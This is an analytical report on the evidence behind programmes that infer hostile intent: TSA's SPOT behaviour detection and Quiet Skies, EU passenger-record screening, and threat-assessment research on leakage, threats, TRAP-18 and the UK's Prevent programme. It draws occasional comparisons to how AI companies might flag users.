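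TSA also offered more encouraging stories, such as one in which two teams of officers had separately picked out the same "extremist". GAO replied that without a valid comparison, nobody could say whether officers would have done as well by stopping people at random.

In May 2013 the department's Inspector General concluded that TSA could not accurately assess SPOT's effectiveness because it had no system of performance measures. According to GAO, TSA had by then drawn up a plan with 40 measures, but expected to need at least three more years before it could report whether the programme worked.

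### Terrorism suspects who used SPOT airports

The 2010 audit also examined the travel of people whom the authorities had linked to terrorism. GAO found that at least 16 of the key suspects in six plots had passed through airports with SPOT, on at least 23 occasions. One of them flew from Newark to Pakistan in August 2008 for terrorist training. He later pleaded guilty to supporting al-Qaeda, and had wanted to attack the New York subway.

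These cases are limited evidence against SPOT. GAO could not confirm that behaviour detection officers were at the checkpoints when the suspects went through. The referral database contained no names, so it could not show whether officers had flagged any of them. A man travelling to a training camp with nothing illegal in his bag may also have had little reason to fear a search.

SPOT was also unlikely to catch them because it flagged so few passengers. Passengers boarded flights at SPOT airports about 2 billion times between 2004 and 2008, and officers sent about 152,000 people for extra screening, or one for every 13,000 boardings. Sensitivity is the false positive rate multiplied by the likelihood ratio, so even if the ratio of 52 were correct and applied to terrorists, SPOT would have flagged a terrorist only about once in 250 trips. The expected number of flags in 23 trips is about 0.09.

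The 23 trips are therefore weak evidence that the cues were useless, since a screener with excellent cues would probably also have flagged none of them. They also show how little protection a screener can offer when it flags so few people.

GAO suggested studying checkpoint video of people later charged with terrorism offences to see whether they had shown any of the cues. This would have supplied some ground truth about real suspects. According to GAO, TSA looked into the idea and reported in 2012 that most checkpoints had too few well-placed cameras, and that the images were not good enough to study behaviour.

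### Differences between officers

Even good cues are of little use if officers cannot agree on when they see them. GAO compared 2,199 officers at 49 airports in fiscal years 2011 and 2012. Officers averaged 1.6 SPOT referrals per 160 hours of work (about four weeks), but individual rates ranged from 0 to 26. At least 76 officers were not involved in any referral over the two years.

Some of this variation may have been legitimate, because officers at different airports see different passengers and an officer on a quiet shift may have nobody to refer. The airport where an officer worked explained more of the variation than anything else GAO examined. Officers' characteristics, such as experience, age and race, together explained only about 3%. Differences in passenger numbers did not fully account for the gap between airports. TSA suggested other explanations, including the mix of passengers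 and how readily the local police responded, but could not supply data for the right period to test them.

Twenty-one of 25 behaviour detection officers told GAO that some cues were open to interpretation, and officials at TSA headquarters agreed. Four of the 25 thought newer officers might be quicker to see a cue.

The right test would be to show several officers the same video and compare their scores. TSA planned a study of inter-rater reliability for 2014, about seven years after deploying the programme. The contractor for the 2011 study had earlier doubted that the cues were well enough defined. It proposed working with officers to define them better before the main test began, but TSA went ahead without that step.

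Tiredness may also have made officers less consistent. TSA assumed in its planning that an officer could meaningfully assess 450 passengers an hour, or one every eight seconds, but it had collected no data to check this. Paul Ekman, whose research on emotion TSA had cited in support of SPOT, told GAO that nobody had established how long officers could keep up such observation before fatigue made them less effective.

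### Behaviour or appearance?

Screeners who claim to judge behaviour may be responding to people's appearance instead. GAO describes a small 2010 study of a similar programme in another country. In its first phase, passengers selected for their behaviour were more likely than randomly selected passengers to be referred to security officials for further questioning, which seemed to show that behaviour detection worked.

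But the two groups also differed in physical attributes. In the second phase, the researchers compared the selected passengers with others who matched them physically, and the difference in follow-up rates disappeared. They concluded that the apparent benefit "was more the result of profiling" than of observing behaviour.

The sample was small, and being sent for more questions is a weak measure of outcome because it depends on an official's opinion. If the officials were suspicious of people with a certain appearance, they would question matched passengers just as often whether or not the behaviour meant anything. The study still shows how a comparison with random passengers can mislead. The 2011 study of SPOT made only that comparison, so it could not separate the effect of behaviour from that of appearance.

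SPOT's rules barred officers from considering race, ethnicity, religion or national origin unless specific intelligence justified it. Officers at three airports allegedly broke these rules.

- At Newark, TSA investigators concluded in 2010 that a manager had directed some profiling of passengers. They found no evidence of quotas, but many officers believed that making more referrals led to promotion. TSA dismissed the manager.
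- At Honolulu, a TSA investigation in 2011 found no evidence to support the allegations.
- At Boston, officers complained in 2012 that colleagues were choosing passengers by race or ethnicity to raise the number they referred to the police. The Inspector General interviewed 73 officers and found no indication of racial profiling to meet quotas, but did find evidence of "appearance profiling".

GAO asked a sample of 25 officers about profiling. Twenty said they had not seen any, and five said it was happening at their airports, including at least one officer at each of the four airports GAO visited. Another seven officers contacted GAO to report it. GAO did not verify these accounts, and the referral data could not show whether profiling had occurred because the database had no field for race.

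Profiling could also have made SPOT look more effective than it was. The most common reason for arrest in the earlier period was being in the country illegally. An officer who picked out people who looked foreign would probably find more immigration offences than one who picked people at random, and the resulting arrests would be counted as successes. The Newark manager had told officers to look for passports without valid visas or entry stamps and to refer their holders, although this was never part of SPOT. Such a practice could raise the number of arrests even if officers recognised no signs of fear.

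### The department's defence

The Department of Homeland Security rejected GAO's 2013 recommendation to limit funding for behaviour detection until TSA had scientific evidence for it. The department argued in part that laboratory lies are too trivial to show how people behave when the stakes are high. GAO answered that the research also covered serious cases, such as police interviews with an accused murderer. Even if the department's objection is sound, it only removes some of the evidence against SPOT and doesn't provide any evidence that the programme works.

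The department said it had such evidence in unpublished government studies. In 2010, however, it could not provide GAO with contacts for the defence and intelligence research it cited, so GAO could not check the findings. National Research Council officials advised caution about building a programme on work that outside experts had not reviewed.

The department also complained that GAO had ignored what passengers said. It described talking to passengers as a large part of the officers' work, since officers could check whether a traveller's story matched his documents and behaviour. GAO replied that these conversations were voluntary and took place after officers had selected the passenger. That reply is not quite complete, because officers also spoke briefly to some people in the queue. But these brief exchanges were very different from the structured questioning that has worked well in experiments.

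In 2011, TSA tried something closer to that in a pilot called Assessor, in which specially trained officers interviewed every passenger at a checkpoint. Officers had trouble keeping the new cues separate from SPOT's, and TSA warned in its own report on the pilot that many of the new cues were ambiguous enough to permit profiling. TSA had discontinued the pilot by February 2013.

### Deterrence and the cost of an attack

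TSA also argued that SPOT could deter terrorists. It had placed officers at only some airports and occasionally sent them to others, so an attacker could not be sure of avoiding them. GAO accepted that deterrence is difficult to measure, but wanted TSA to develop ways of showing what the programme had achieved.

The findings about cues and arrests do not rule out the argument that SPOT deters attackers, because a deterrent does not need to be accurate. But random searches might deter attackers too, without requiring officers to memorise 94 cues. GAO therefore recommended a cost-benefit analysis comparing SPOT with alternatives such as random screening. TSA said it planned to do one but had not started by August 2013, and GAO closed the recommendation as not implemented.

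The best argument for SPOT is TSA's 2012 analysis of the programme's return on investment. TSA assumed losses of $50 billion a year, equivalent to one attack on the scale of 11 September 2001 every year. SPOT cost about $200 million a year, so on that assumption it would pay for itself by preventing 0.4% of the losses.

The conclusion depends heavily on how often such attacks would otherwise happen, and GAO noted that TSA had not explained the frequency it assumed. If attacks would otherwise happen once a century, SPOT would have to prevent 40% of them to break even. That is about a hundred times the sensitivity calculated above from the study's most favourable ratio, so nearly all of the benefit would have to come from deterrence, for which TSA had no data. The analysis also relied on the 2011 study as evidence that the officers were effective.

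Finally, the department warned that cutting one layer of security could weaken the others. GAO replied that TSA had never measured what SPOT added to those layers, and had removed screening equipment that proved ineffective or unnecessary.

### The evidence for the revised cues

After the 2013 audit, TSA cut its list of cues from 94 to 36 and hired a contractor to search for research that supported them. The revised list included the way a person swallows and how wide open their eyes are. In 2017 TSA gave GAO 178 sources as evidence.

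GAO defined valid evidence as original research that meets generally accepted research standards and applies to the specific cue it is cited to support. A newspaper story about a nervous bomber would fail this test because it is not research, and a sound experiment on eye contact would fail if TSA had cited it for a cue about swallowing.

| Type of source | Number |
|---|---|
| News articles, opinion pieces, presentations by police or industry groups, and screenshots of medical websites | 137 |
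| Literature reviews and other publications with no original data or analysis | 21 |
| Original research that did not meet accepted standards | 5 |
| Sound original research that did not apply to the cue in question | 12 |
| Valid evidence | 3 |

The three valid sources supported eight cues, seven of which had only one source each. The other 28 cues had no valid evidence.

The standard is reasonable even for literature reviews, which can be a good guide to a field. A review that presents no data of its own cannot show whether a particular cue works, and TSA could have cited the underlying experiments instead. It had had seven years to find them since GAO first criticised the lack of validation.

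GAO reviewed the support for each cue separately. The 28 cues without valid evidence were not necessarily worthless, because researchers may never have tested them. Valid evidence for the other eight does not show that officers could recognise them in a busy queue, or that adding them up would identify people who meant harm. A test of the whole procedure would still have been necessary.

### How the programme ended

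In March 2015 Congress withheld $25 million from TSA's headquarters budget until the agency reported on its evidence for behaviour detection and its plans to collect better data. TSA submitted a report that August. It described the revised cues, a pilot of new procedures that was already under way, and plans to test their effectiveness and to study whether they singled out particular ethnic or religious groups.

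The department meanwhile requested funding for fewer officers in its 2016 and 2017 budgets, which saved about $72 million. In fiscal year 2017 TSA ended SPOT's successor as a separate programme and abolished the job of behaviour detection officer. It moved about 2,660 officers and $196 million into the ordinary screening workforce to help with growing passenger numbers. TSA officials told GAO that its recommendation was one of several factors in the decision to cut officer numbers.

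## Selecting travellers by data rules: Quiet Skies and European passenger records

TSA also selected passengers using their travel records, without relying on officers' observations. On 25 December 2009, a man flying from Amsterdam to Detroit tried to set off explosives hidden in his underwear. He was not on the government's watchlist of known or suspected terrorists, so in 2010 TSA began writing rules to find people like him in travel records. Those rules grew into a programme called Quiet Skies, in which a computer applied the same rules to everyone's records before anybody looked at the person. It is the closest US government parallel to an AI company that scores users by their account histories.

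### How Quiet Skies worked

GAO described the system in a 2019 audit. TSA analysts turned intelligence reports into rules, which might pick out passengers in a certain age range on flights from a particular country. A customs computer checked passenger data, such as citizenship and itinerary, against the rules. Under a programme called Silent Partner, passengers who matched had a pat-down and a more thorough bag search before flying to the United States. Quiet Skies used about 7% of these rules to keep searching people on later flights within or out of the United States. After a set time or number of flights, TSA moved them to a "cleared list".

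In March 2018 TSA also began sending armed air marshals to follow these passengers. The marshals took notes if a passenger was fidgeting, sweating, trembling or staring, according to the Los Angeles Times' *TSA program kept surveilling some travelers without reason, audit finds* (2020). The Points Guy, a travel site, reports that the marshals' checklist also included going to the bathroom, touching one's face and a jumping Adam's apple. Mueller and Stewart, who study the costs and benefits of aviation security, write in *The TSA has a new program that could spy on you* (2018) that marshals watched about 35 of the more than two million passengers who flew each day.

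The first stage used travel history, which a computer can check, and some travel patterns may be rare enough among harmless passengers to be informative. In the second stage, marshals watched for behaviour such as fidgeting and using the lavatory. Fidgeting is the kind of cue that had worked so badly in SPOT, and innocent people use the lavatory about as often as anyone else. The marshals also knew that the passenger was on a list, which could make ordinary restlessness look suspicious.

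### What TSA measured

Officials told GAO that their only assessment of the rules was a count of how many Quiet Skies passengers from January 2014 to July 2018 the government later added to its terrorist watchlist. The count did not cover the other 93% of the rules, and TSA had no comparable figure for other passengers.

In 2020, TSA's head, David Pekoske, wrote in reply to a critical audit that 58 people selected by Quiet Skies since 2014 had later been added to the watchlist. He concluded, the Los Angeles Times reports, that Quiet Skies passengers were about 30 times more likely than a random passenger to pose a high risk.

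That would be a likelihood ratio of roughly 30, far better than anything people achieve by watching strangers. But the watchlist is a proxy outcome, and a particularly poor one here, because some rules selected people for a link to someone already on the watchlist, and the same link could later help to put them on it too. In that case the 58 would be evidence that two parts of the government were suspicious of the same associations. A random passenger is also a poor comparison, since most people on domestic flights have not just returned from abroad. A fairer test would compare selected passengers with others who had arrived from the same places but narrowly missed matching a rule.

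The audit Pekoske was answering, issued by the Homeland Security Inspector General in November 2020, concluded that TSA had not properly planned, implemented or managed Quiet Skies. According to HSToday, TSA had set conditions for running the programme, such as quarterly reviews of the rules, but no goals for what it should achieve or measures of whether it worked. Software faults in 2017 and 2018 had also kept passengers on the list after TSA should have removed them. Other listed passengers missed the extra search because airlines had not marked their boarding passes. TSA accepted the auditors' two recommendations, which were to set up central oversight with performance measures and to document and check the programme's work. It rejected the conclusion that it had not shown any benefit.

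The Inspector General also found that the marshals' surveillance had gone beyond TSA's privacy guidance, which limited the use of Quiet Skies data to checkpoint searches. TSA did not change the guidance until April 2019, a year after the surveillance began. An AI company could expand its use of data in the same way if it built a score to decide which conversations staff should read and later used that score to decide whom to report.

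### What "no attack stopped" can prove

Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem ended Quiet Skies on 5 June 2025. The Hill's *Noem ending TSA Quiet Skies traveler surveillance program* quotes the department's announcement that the programme had "failed to stop a single terrorist attack" while costing $200 million a year.

Most of that money probably paid for air marshals, since HSToday puts the total cost of the intelligence work at only about $1.2 million for the six years before the surveillance began. Ending the programme may therefore have freed marshals for other flights without saving much money. Tristan Leavitt, whose organisation represents several marshals, told a hearing in September 2025 that he had no reason to believe anyone had lost their job (Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, *Examining the Weaponization of the Quiet Skies Program*, 2026).

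Stopping no attack counts heavily against a programme only if there were attacks to stop. If attempts come independently at a steady rate of a per year, and the programme stops a share s of them, the chance that it stops none in t years is:

e^(−ast)

The table applies this to the 13 years of Quiet Skies, assuming an excellent programme that would have stopped half of all attempts.

| Attempted attacks | Expected number stopped | Chance of stopping none |
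|---|---|---|
| One a year | 6.5 | 0.15% |
| One a decade | 0.65 | 52% |
| One a century | 0.065 | 94% |

A useless programme would stop no attempts in any row of the table. If there were an attempt every year, 13 years without stopping one would be almost conclusive evidence against Quiet Skies. But if there were only one attempt a decade, that record would be only about twice as likely for a useless programme as for an excellent one.

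Attempts to attack airliners were evidently rare. Mueller and Stewart found no attacks or attempted attacks on airliners leaving American airports between 11 September 2001 and August 2018. If plotters had tried every year, some whom the rules missed would have come to light. Nobody could measure the rules' sensitivity because there were no attackers to flag.

The record also cannot show that the money was wasted. Quiet Skies would pay for itself by preventing one attack like that of 11 September every 250 years, using the cost TSA assigned to such an attack when it defended SPOT. Thirteen years without one are too few to tell whether the programme prevented attacks at that rate or prevented none. But the same arithmetic would justify almost any programme, so it cannot replace evidence that Quiet Skies reduced the risk.

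Arrests and travel denials are better evidence of whether Quiet Skies worked, because they should happen more often than attacks. The journalist Matt Taibbi told the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee that the programme had never led to an arrest. The Points Guy reports that the Inspector General found only one passenger denied travel in fiscal years 2015 to 2019. A programme that regularly found people preparing attacks should have led to some arrests, even if no plot ever reached an aircraft.

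There may have been little for the rules to find. Harper (2025) argues in his written testimony to the same hearing, *Counterterrorism Security Conundrums and the Demerits of Watch-Listing*, that terrorist attacks are too rare to form a pattern that an agency could search for. Banks, by contrast, see card fraud every day and can learn what it looks like. An AI company is in the same position as a bank when it looks for spam or petty fraud, but its position is closer to TSA's when it looks for users planning mass murder.

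### Whether deterrence explains the silence

Defenders of such programmes can reply that nobody attacked because the security worked. TSA compared Quiet Skies to putting a police officer on a beat that needs "increased watch and deterrence" (Travel Market Report, *TSA ‘Quiet Skies’ Tracking Ordinary Americans in Airports and on Flights*). Mark Crowder, an air marshal who strongly criticised the programme at the Senate hearing, still thought that marshals deter terrorists, because terrorists cannot know which flights have marshals on board.

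Crowder's argument supports having marshals but not using Quiet Skies to choose their flights. The public did not learn of the programme until July 2018, so attackers could hardly have known to fear it during its first six years. They might have noticed the extra searches, but a group could have exploited these by sending several members on harmless trips and then using one who had not received the extra searches.

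Mueller and Stewart test the broader claim. Someone deterred from attacking an airliner could easily attack a restaurant, a sporting event or the queue at an airport checkpoint instead. If security were deterring large numbers of attackers, there should have been far more violence in such places, yet Islamist terrorists had killed about six people a year in the United States since 2001. This is good evidence against mass deterrence, but weaker evidence against the deterrence of one or two determined groups, who might have been interested only in aircraft. Preventing a single large attack could justify a great deal of spending.

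Deterrence, stronger cockpit doors and a shortage of terrorists could each explain an absence of attacks, so that absence is not evidence for one explanation over the others. In 2017 GAO found that TSA had no information on whether air marshals deterred attacks, although officials called deterrence one of the marshals' main contributions. GAO recommended looking for ways to measure the effect. One way might be to examine how captured plotters chose their targets and what had put them off others.

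### The dispute over who was targeted

Noem also called Quiet Skies a "political rolodex of the Biden administration". The accusation rests largely on the case of Tulsi Gabbard, a former Democratic congresswoman who supported Donald Trump in 2024 and later became Director of National Intelligence. Leavitt testified that TSA added her to the list on 23 July 2024, the day after she criticised Kamala Harris on television. He pointed out that officials used her congressional portrait, so they knew who she was. He also asked why Mick Mulvaney, who had attended the same Vatican conference as Gabbard, was not listed.

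The committee's Democrats replied, citing TSA records, that Gabbard's booking first matched a rule on 20 July, two days before the interview (HSGAC Minority, 2025). They said a person on the terrorist watchlist had booked her flight, and his contact details were in her reservation. TSA told the committee in September 2025, under the Trump administration, that the match was automatic and that no official had influenced it. TSA cleared her on 2 August under that rule's normal limit of three encounters or 20 days. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House committee, said selection had worked the same way under both parties (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Thompson Statement on Kristi Noem Continuing to Play Politics* (2025)).

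The dates are strong evidence that the interview did not cause the match, and a rule based on who booked a ticket could select one conference guest and not another. The portrait shows that staff recognised Gabbard, but not that they chose her. Even if a computer adds names by the same rules for everyone, officials can still do favours when they remove them. The Washington Times (2025) reports that William Shaheen, the husband of a Democratic senator, was listed after travelling with a terrorism suspect and removed after the senator objected.

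Neither side's argument has much bearing on whether the rules found terrorists, because officials can abuse a rule that works or apply a useless one impartially. But Gabbard's case illustrates how little a match may reveal about intent. The match showed only that a suspect had booked her ticket, much as an AI company might find that a banned user's card had paid for someone else's account.

### European passenger name records

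The European Union requires its member states to screen air travellers by similar means, though for serious crime as well as terrorism. Wernick, Söderholm and Medlar (2025) describe the system in *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance*. Airlines send each country's passenger information unit a booking's passenger name record (PNR), which includes names, payment details and travel documents. The unit's software checks the record in two ways before the flight arrives or leaves.

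The first check compares the record with databases, such as police and customs files and the Schengen Information System, which European police forces share. The second applies criteria set in advance. A hypothetical criterion would select people who paid cash for a ticket the day before flying on a route popular with drug couriers. A member of staff must review every match before the unit passes it to the police, customs or border guards.

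A passport or date of birth can often show whether a traveller flagged by a database match is the person listed. If he was flagged for fitting pre-set criteria, the match shows only that he resembles an offender, and no document can settle whether he is one. An AI company faces the same difference between recognising a banned user who has returned and judging a new user by a pattern of requests.

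The EU's Court of Justice upheld this kind of screening in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022) but limited it. States may screen all flights within the EU only when they face a genuine terrorist threat that is present or foreseeable. Otherwise they may screen only particular routes or travel patterns where there are grounds for it. The court generally ruled out self-learning systems that change their own criteria without human intervention. It also barred units from passing on a match if the reviewer lacks reasonable suspicion or thinks the result is discriminatory.

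Wernick and colleagues object that the court did not address the base-rate problem. They estimate that even a system that was right 99.9% of the time would wrongly flag about 500,000 people a year, and that removing bias from the criteria would not change this. The figure implies about 500 million screened passengers. Suppose that one in 100,000 of them is a terrorist or serious criminal, and that the software catches all 5,000. Only about 1% of the people flagged would be true matches. If reviewers then confirmed every true match and a tenth of the false ones, the police would receive 55,000 names, of which 9% would be right.

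The objection is sound, but it does not show that the screening is unjustified. When a reviewer dismisses a false match, the traveller loses some privacy and perhaps nothing else, so low precision may be tolerable at that stage. The court's requirement of reasonable suspicion is meant to protect people from anything worse. But the court set no acceptable error rate for the reviewers and, as Wernick and colleagues note, did not define what counts as a true positive, so nobody can tell from the judgment whether a unit's reviewers are good enough.

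Public opinion is unlikely to limit how many innocent travellers are flagged. The same study, a representative survey of 1,550 adults in Finland, found that people accepted an average false positive rate of 14.7% for air travel. At that rate, screening 500 million passengers a year would flag more than 70 million innocent people. Finns have unusually high trust in their authorities, and the researchers also suspect that people find it hard to consider harms to other people's privacy.

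### What the programmes needed to record

TSA already had a good group to compare with Quiet Skies passengers. According to GAO, TSA's computers also picked passengers at random for the same thorough search. TSA could have recorded what officers found in both groups, without telling the officers why they were searching each person. GAO suggested using the search results, and officials said they were considering it but had not yet chosen a comparison group. The customs agency that ran the computer system already reviewed its own inspection results daily.

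To test the surveillance, TSA could have had marshals also watch some unlisted passengers, without telling them who was listed. If the marshals reported fidgeting equally often in both groups, TSA would have learned that their notes added nothing. TSA also needed a log of how many people each rule selected, who removed them and why, and when the rule changed. Officials told GAO that about 90% of rule changes took effect on verbal approval, with written justification later. Without exact dates, an evaluator could not tell which version of a rule had selected a passenger.

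A European unit would need to count database matches and criteria matches separately, because accurate matches against lists of wanted persons could hide poor predictions from the criteria. For each kind, it should record how many matches the reviewers rejected, how many they passed on, and what the police established. Those figures would give the system's precision but not its sensitivity, which is the share of offenders it matches. Checking a random sample of unmatched passengers would hardly help, because if one passenger in 100,000 were an offender, a sample of 100,000 would contain about one. It would be more efficient to start with people later convicted of terrorism or serious crime, find out which of them had flown beforehand, and count how many of those the system had matched.

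## What attackers say and do beforehand: evidence from threat assessment

People who investigate an attack often find that there were warnings. The gunman may have told his girlfriend that he was going to shoot people at work, collected weapons for weeks and read everything he could find about earlier massacres. Threat assessment is the practice of using this kind of evidence to judge whether a particular person is moving towards an attack. It grew out of US Secret Service research on attacks on public officials.

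The evidence from threat assessment is the best reason to believe that hostile intent can sometimes be inferred. Buying weapons and scouting a building are parts of a plan, whereas fidgeting is at best a distant effect of one. An innocent traveller also has many reasons to look nervous, but far fewer to tell a friend that he plans to kill people.

### How often attackers tell someone

When a would-be attacker tells someone else beforehand that they intend to do harm, researchers call it leakage. Peterson, Erickson and colleagues (2021), in *Communication of Intent to Do Harm Preceding Mass Public Shootings*, studied 170 people who carried out mass shootings that each killed at least four people in US public places between 1966 and 2019. They searched diaries, court records, news reports and other public sources, and found leakage in 79 cases (46.5%). The table shows this result alongside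 those of the earlier studies they cite.

| Attackers | Sample | What researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public mass shooters, 1966–2019 | 170 people | Told a third party of an intent to do harm | 46.5% |
| Public mass shooters, 1990–2014 | 115 people | Leakage | 58% |
| School attackers (US Secret Service) | 37 shootings | At least one other person knew beforehand | 81% |
| Adolescent mass murderers | 34 people | Made threatening statements | 58% |
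| Adult mass murderers | 30 people | Some form of leakage | 67% |
| Perpetrators of the deadliest shootings, 1998–2018 | 15 shootings | Leaked violent thoughts or intent | 87% |

The percentages differ partly because the researchers counted different things. A classmate's knowledge of a planned shooting is much better evidence than a violent remark the classmate overheard. The range is even wider for people who kill a partner. *Leaking in Intimate Partner Homicide*, a systematic review, found 39 publications, across which the share of killers who had announced their intention ranged from 16% to 97%.

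The depth of the investigation also affects how much leakage is found. Reporters and police dig further into the deadliest shootings and attacks on schools, so they are more likely to find a friend who heard something. Peterson and colleagues accept that some attackers may have leaked plans without the public learning of it, in which case 46.5% is too low.

In the same data, young attackers were more likely to leak than older ones. Of the 21 shooters aged 20 or under, 18 (86%) had leaked, compared with 61 of the 149 older shooters (41%). Twelve of the 13 who attacked schools below college level had leaked, but with so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for that share runs from about 64% to almost 100%.

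Only 35 of the 170 shooters (21%) had specifically threatened a shooting, and the other 44 who leaked had talked about violence more generally. Those who leaked mostly told people who knew them, such as colleagues, wives and girlfriends. Two told the police and three told a mental health professional. The records also show a high degree of planning in 46 cases and an interest in earlier mass shootings in 40, though these counts probably miss preparation that nobody discovered.

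The Secret Service has also examined 67 plots against American schools that were foiled between 2006 and 2018. Such cases show that leakage can save lives, because classmates often hear of a plot and report it. But they are a poor guide to how common leakage is, since a plotter who tells nobody is much less likely to be caught in time, and so less likely to appear in a study of averted attacks.

### The missing comparison group

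All these studies start with people who attacked or plotted to, so they estimate the chance that an attacker leaked their intent. A teacher who has just overheard a threat needs to know the chance that someone who says such a thing will attack. That chance depends on how many harmless people say similar things, which can't be estimated from a study that includes only attackers.

Suppose that 10 of a country's 10 million pupils will attack their school this year, and that 9 of the 10 talk about it beforehand. The table shows how strongly such a remark would predict an attack under three assumptions about how many other pupils make similar remarks. All the numbers are hypothetical.

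| Other pupils who make similar remarks | Number of them | Likelihood ratio of a remark | Chance that a pupil who makes one will attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | 90 | 1 in 11,000 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 900 | 1 in 1,100 |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 9,000 | 1 in 112 |

A researcher who studied the 10 attackers would report 90% leakage in every row. Yet a head teacher should respond quite differently to a 1 in 112 chance of a massacre than to a 1 in 11,000 chance, and could not tell from the study which applied.

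Few pupils name a date and a weapon, but few attackers do either. Peterson and colleagues argue that assessors who concentrate on specific threats miss chances to intervene, since most of the leakage they found was not specific. They are right about the missed chances, but most of the violent talk from harmless teenagers is vague too. The study cannot show whether the benefit of following up vague remarks would outweigh the extra false alarms.

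### Following people who make threats

Filling the gap requires starting with people who made threats and counting how many acted. Warren, Mullen and colleagues did this in *Threats to kill* (2007) with 613 people convicted in the Australian state of Victoria in 1993 or 1994 of threatening to kill someone. They used police records to trace what each person did over the next ten years.

| Outcome within ten years | People | Share |
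|---|---|---|
| Convicted of a violent offence | 272 | 44% |
| Committed a further offence against the person they had threatened | 85 | 14% |
| Killed someone | 19 | 3% |
| Killed the person they had threatened | 5 | 0.8% |
| Killed themselves | 16 | 2.6% |

Whether threats predict violence therefore depends on which violence one means. The group's homicide rate was more than 100 times what chance would predict, so it is wrong to dismiss threats as mere talk. But 97% of the group had no recorded homicide, and more than 99% did not kill the person they had threatened to kill.

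These were also unusually serious threats. The offence in Victoria requires that the victim was afraid, and surveys in several countries suggest that only about 30% of people who receive a frightening threat report it to the police. For 60% of the group, the threat was a minor part of another crime. Violent reoffending was lower (33%) among people whose main or only offence was the threat and who had stayed out of prison. But the figures may be too low, because much violence never leads to a conviction.

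An older study of psychiatric patients gave a similar result. It followed 100 people referred for assessment after threatening to kill. Five years later, three had committed homicide and four had killed themselves. By contrast, according to Warren and colleagues, research on public figures broadly suggests that threats are irrelevant to predicting violence or even make it less likely. A man who threatens his wife lives with his target and may have hit her before, which is not true of someone who writes an angry letter to a senator. An AI company could badly misjudge risk by applying a rate from one setting to the other.

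Warren and colleagues also tried to predict which threateners would become violent, using mental disorder, substance abuse, age at first conviction and the absence of earlier convictions. Their model identified 67% of those who became violent and wrongly flagged 29% of the rest, a likelihood ratio of 2.3. Of the people it flagged, 64% became violent, but that share was fairly high mainly because 44% of the whole group did.

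### Structured professional judgement

In structured professional judgement, a threat assessor looks for evidence on each of a fixed list of factors, then forms an overall view of how dangerous the person is and what to do about it. The list is meant to stop assessors from overlooking things or relying on a hunch. Assessors do not usually work from a single remark or a formula.

A well-known example is the Terrorist Radicalization Assessment Protocol (TRAP-18), which the psychologist J. Reid Meloy developed to assess people who might commit terrorist violence alone. *Assessing the threat of lone-actor terrorism* (Guldimann and Meloy, 2020) describes the tool's ten "distal characteristics" and eight "proximal warning behaviours". The distal characteristics are long-standing features of a person's life, such as a personal grievance joined to moral outrage, or a history of criminal violence.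 The warning behaviours, which include leakage and fixation, tend to appear closer to an attack.

*The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack*, of which Meloy is a co-author, names four warning behaviours that separated attackers from non-attackers in several studies:

- pathway, meaning research, planning or preparation for an attack
- identification, such as seeing oneself as a soldier for a cause or as the successor to an earlier attacker
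- energy burst, a rise in activity connected with the target
- last resort, the belief that violence is now the only option left.

Professionals treat a cluster of these four as a sign of high or imminent risk. Leakage is not on the list, even though it is very common among attackers. The reason may be that people who never attack also talk about attacking, which studies of attackers alone could not show.

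TRAP-18 has no formal total score. Suppose an assessor finds four items present in each of two men, and has established that the other 14 are absent in the first man but knows nothing about them in the second. A simple count gives both men a 4, but a sensible assessor would close the first case and look for more information about the second man. Similarly, a classifier's score of 0.8 for a conversation doesn't show a reviewer what evidence is missing. However, researchers can easily measure a score's error rates, while assessors' judgements are harder to test because assessors can weigh the items as they see fit.

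*Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools for Violent Extremism* (Brouillette‐Alarie, Hassan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 20 studies of TRAP-18 and five similar tools. Researchers using the tools agreed well with one another. Three studies of TRAP-18 reported agreement of 0.76, 0.90 and 0.95, on scales where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Ordinary practitioners may agree less. With a tool called ERG22+, two experienced researchers reached 0.93 over 50 cases, but 33 trained practitioners reached only 0.47 on one case and 0.59 on another. Eight practitioners using a German tool agreed more closely, at 0.80.

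There is less evidence on validity. In four studies covering 238 people, TRAP-18 totals had a pooled correlation of 0.62 with having committed extremist violence. Established tools for predicting other kinds of violence have correlations of roughly 0.4 to 0.5 and have been tested far more, so the higher figure is as much a reason for doubt as for confidence. The four results ranged from 0.21 to 0.82, and the highest came from a sample with only two attackers. In every study the outcome had already happened, and a researcher who knows that a man killed people may read more into his old posts.

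Brouillette‐Alarie and colleagues found no study that scored people first and then followed them to see who attacked. They also found none that tested the final judgement of low, moderate or high risk, which assessors act on. Nobody knows how many false positives the tools would produce in use. Meloy, who may earn royalties from TRAP-18, is an author of most of its validation studies. The reviewers still regard the tools as useful checklists, but advise against basing important security decisions on them alone. That seems right, especially for teenagers, since every study was of adults.

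### Prevent and the Southport attack

The UK's Prevent programme applies this kind of judgement to thousands of people a year. Teachers, doctors, police officers and members of the public refer people they fear are being drawn into terrorism. Specialist police officers assess each referral and may pass it to a local Channel panel, which includes the council, police, schools and health services. If the panel adopts the case, it offers support such as mentoring, which the person can refuse. Prevent looks for susceptibility to radicalisation, a much broader category than hostile intent.

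Prevent received a record 10,293 referrals in the year to September 2025, 39% more than in the previous year, according to STV News' *Nearly 10,000 people referred to UK anti-terror programme in decade high*. More than a third of them (36%) concerned children between 11 and 15 years old. Panels adopted 1,810 cases, or 18% of referrals, up from 11%. Some of that increase probably comes from a change in counting. The Home Office used to count a case as adopted when the person consented to support, and now counts it when the panel makes its decision, according to its *Individuals referred to and supported through the Prevent Programme* (2025).

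The 18% does not measure Prevent's precision, because panels adopt some cases to find out whether the person is susceptible at all, and an adopted child may never have thought of hurting anyone. Panels may also reject the referral of someone who goes on to attack.

In July 2024 a 17-year-old murdered three girls at a dance class in Southport. His school had referred him to Prevent three times between 2019 and 2021, according to *Lessons for Prevent*, a 2025 review by the barrister David Anderson. STV News reports that officials closed the case each time because they saw no clear evidence of an extremist ideology. He never reached a Channel panel. The MJ reports that an official review later concluded that his obsession with extreme violence and the repeated referrals should have counted even without an ideology.

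The officials were partly answering the wrong question. Whether a boy has an ideology is relevant to whether a terrorist movement is recruiting him, but he can plan a massacre without one. The procedure may have been a valid test for finding recruits, but not for finding people fixated on killing.

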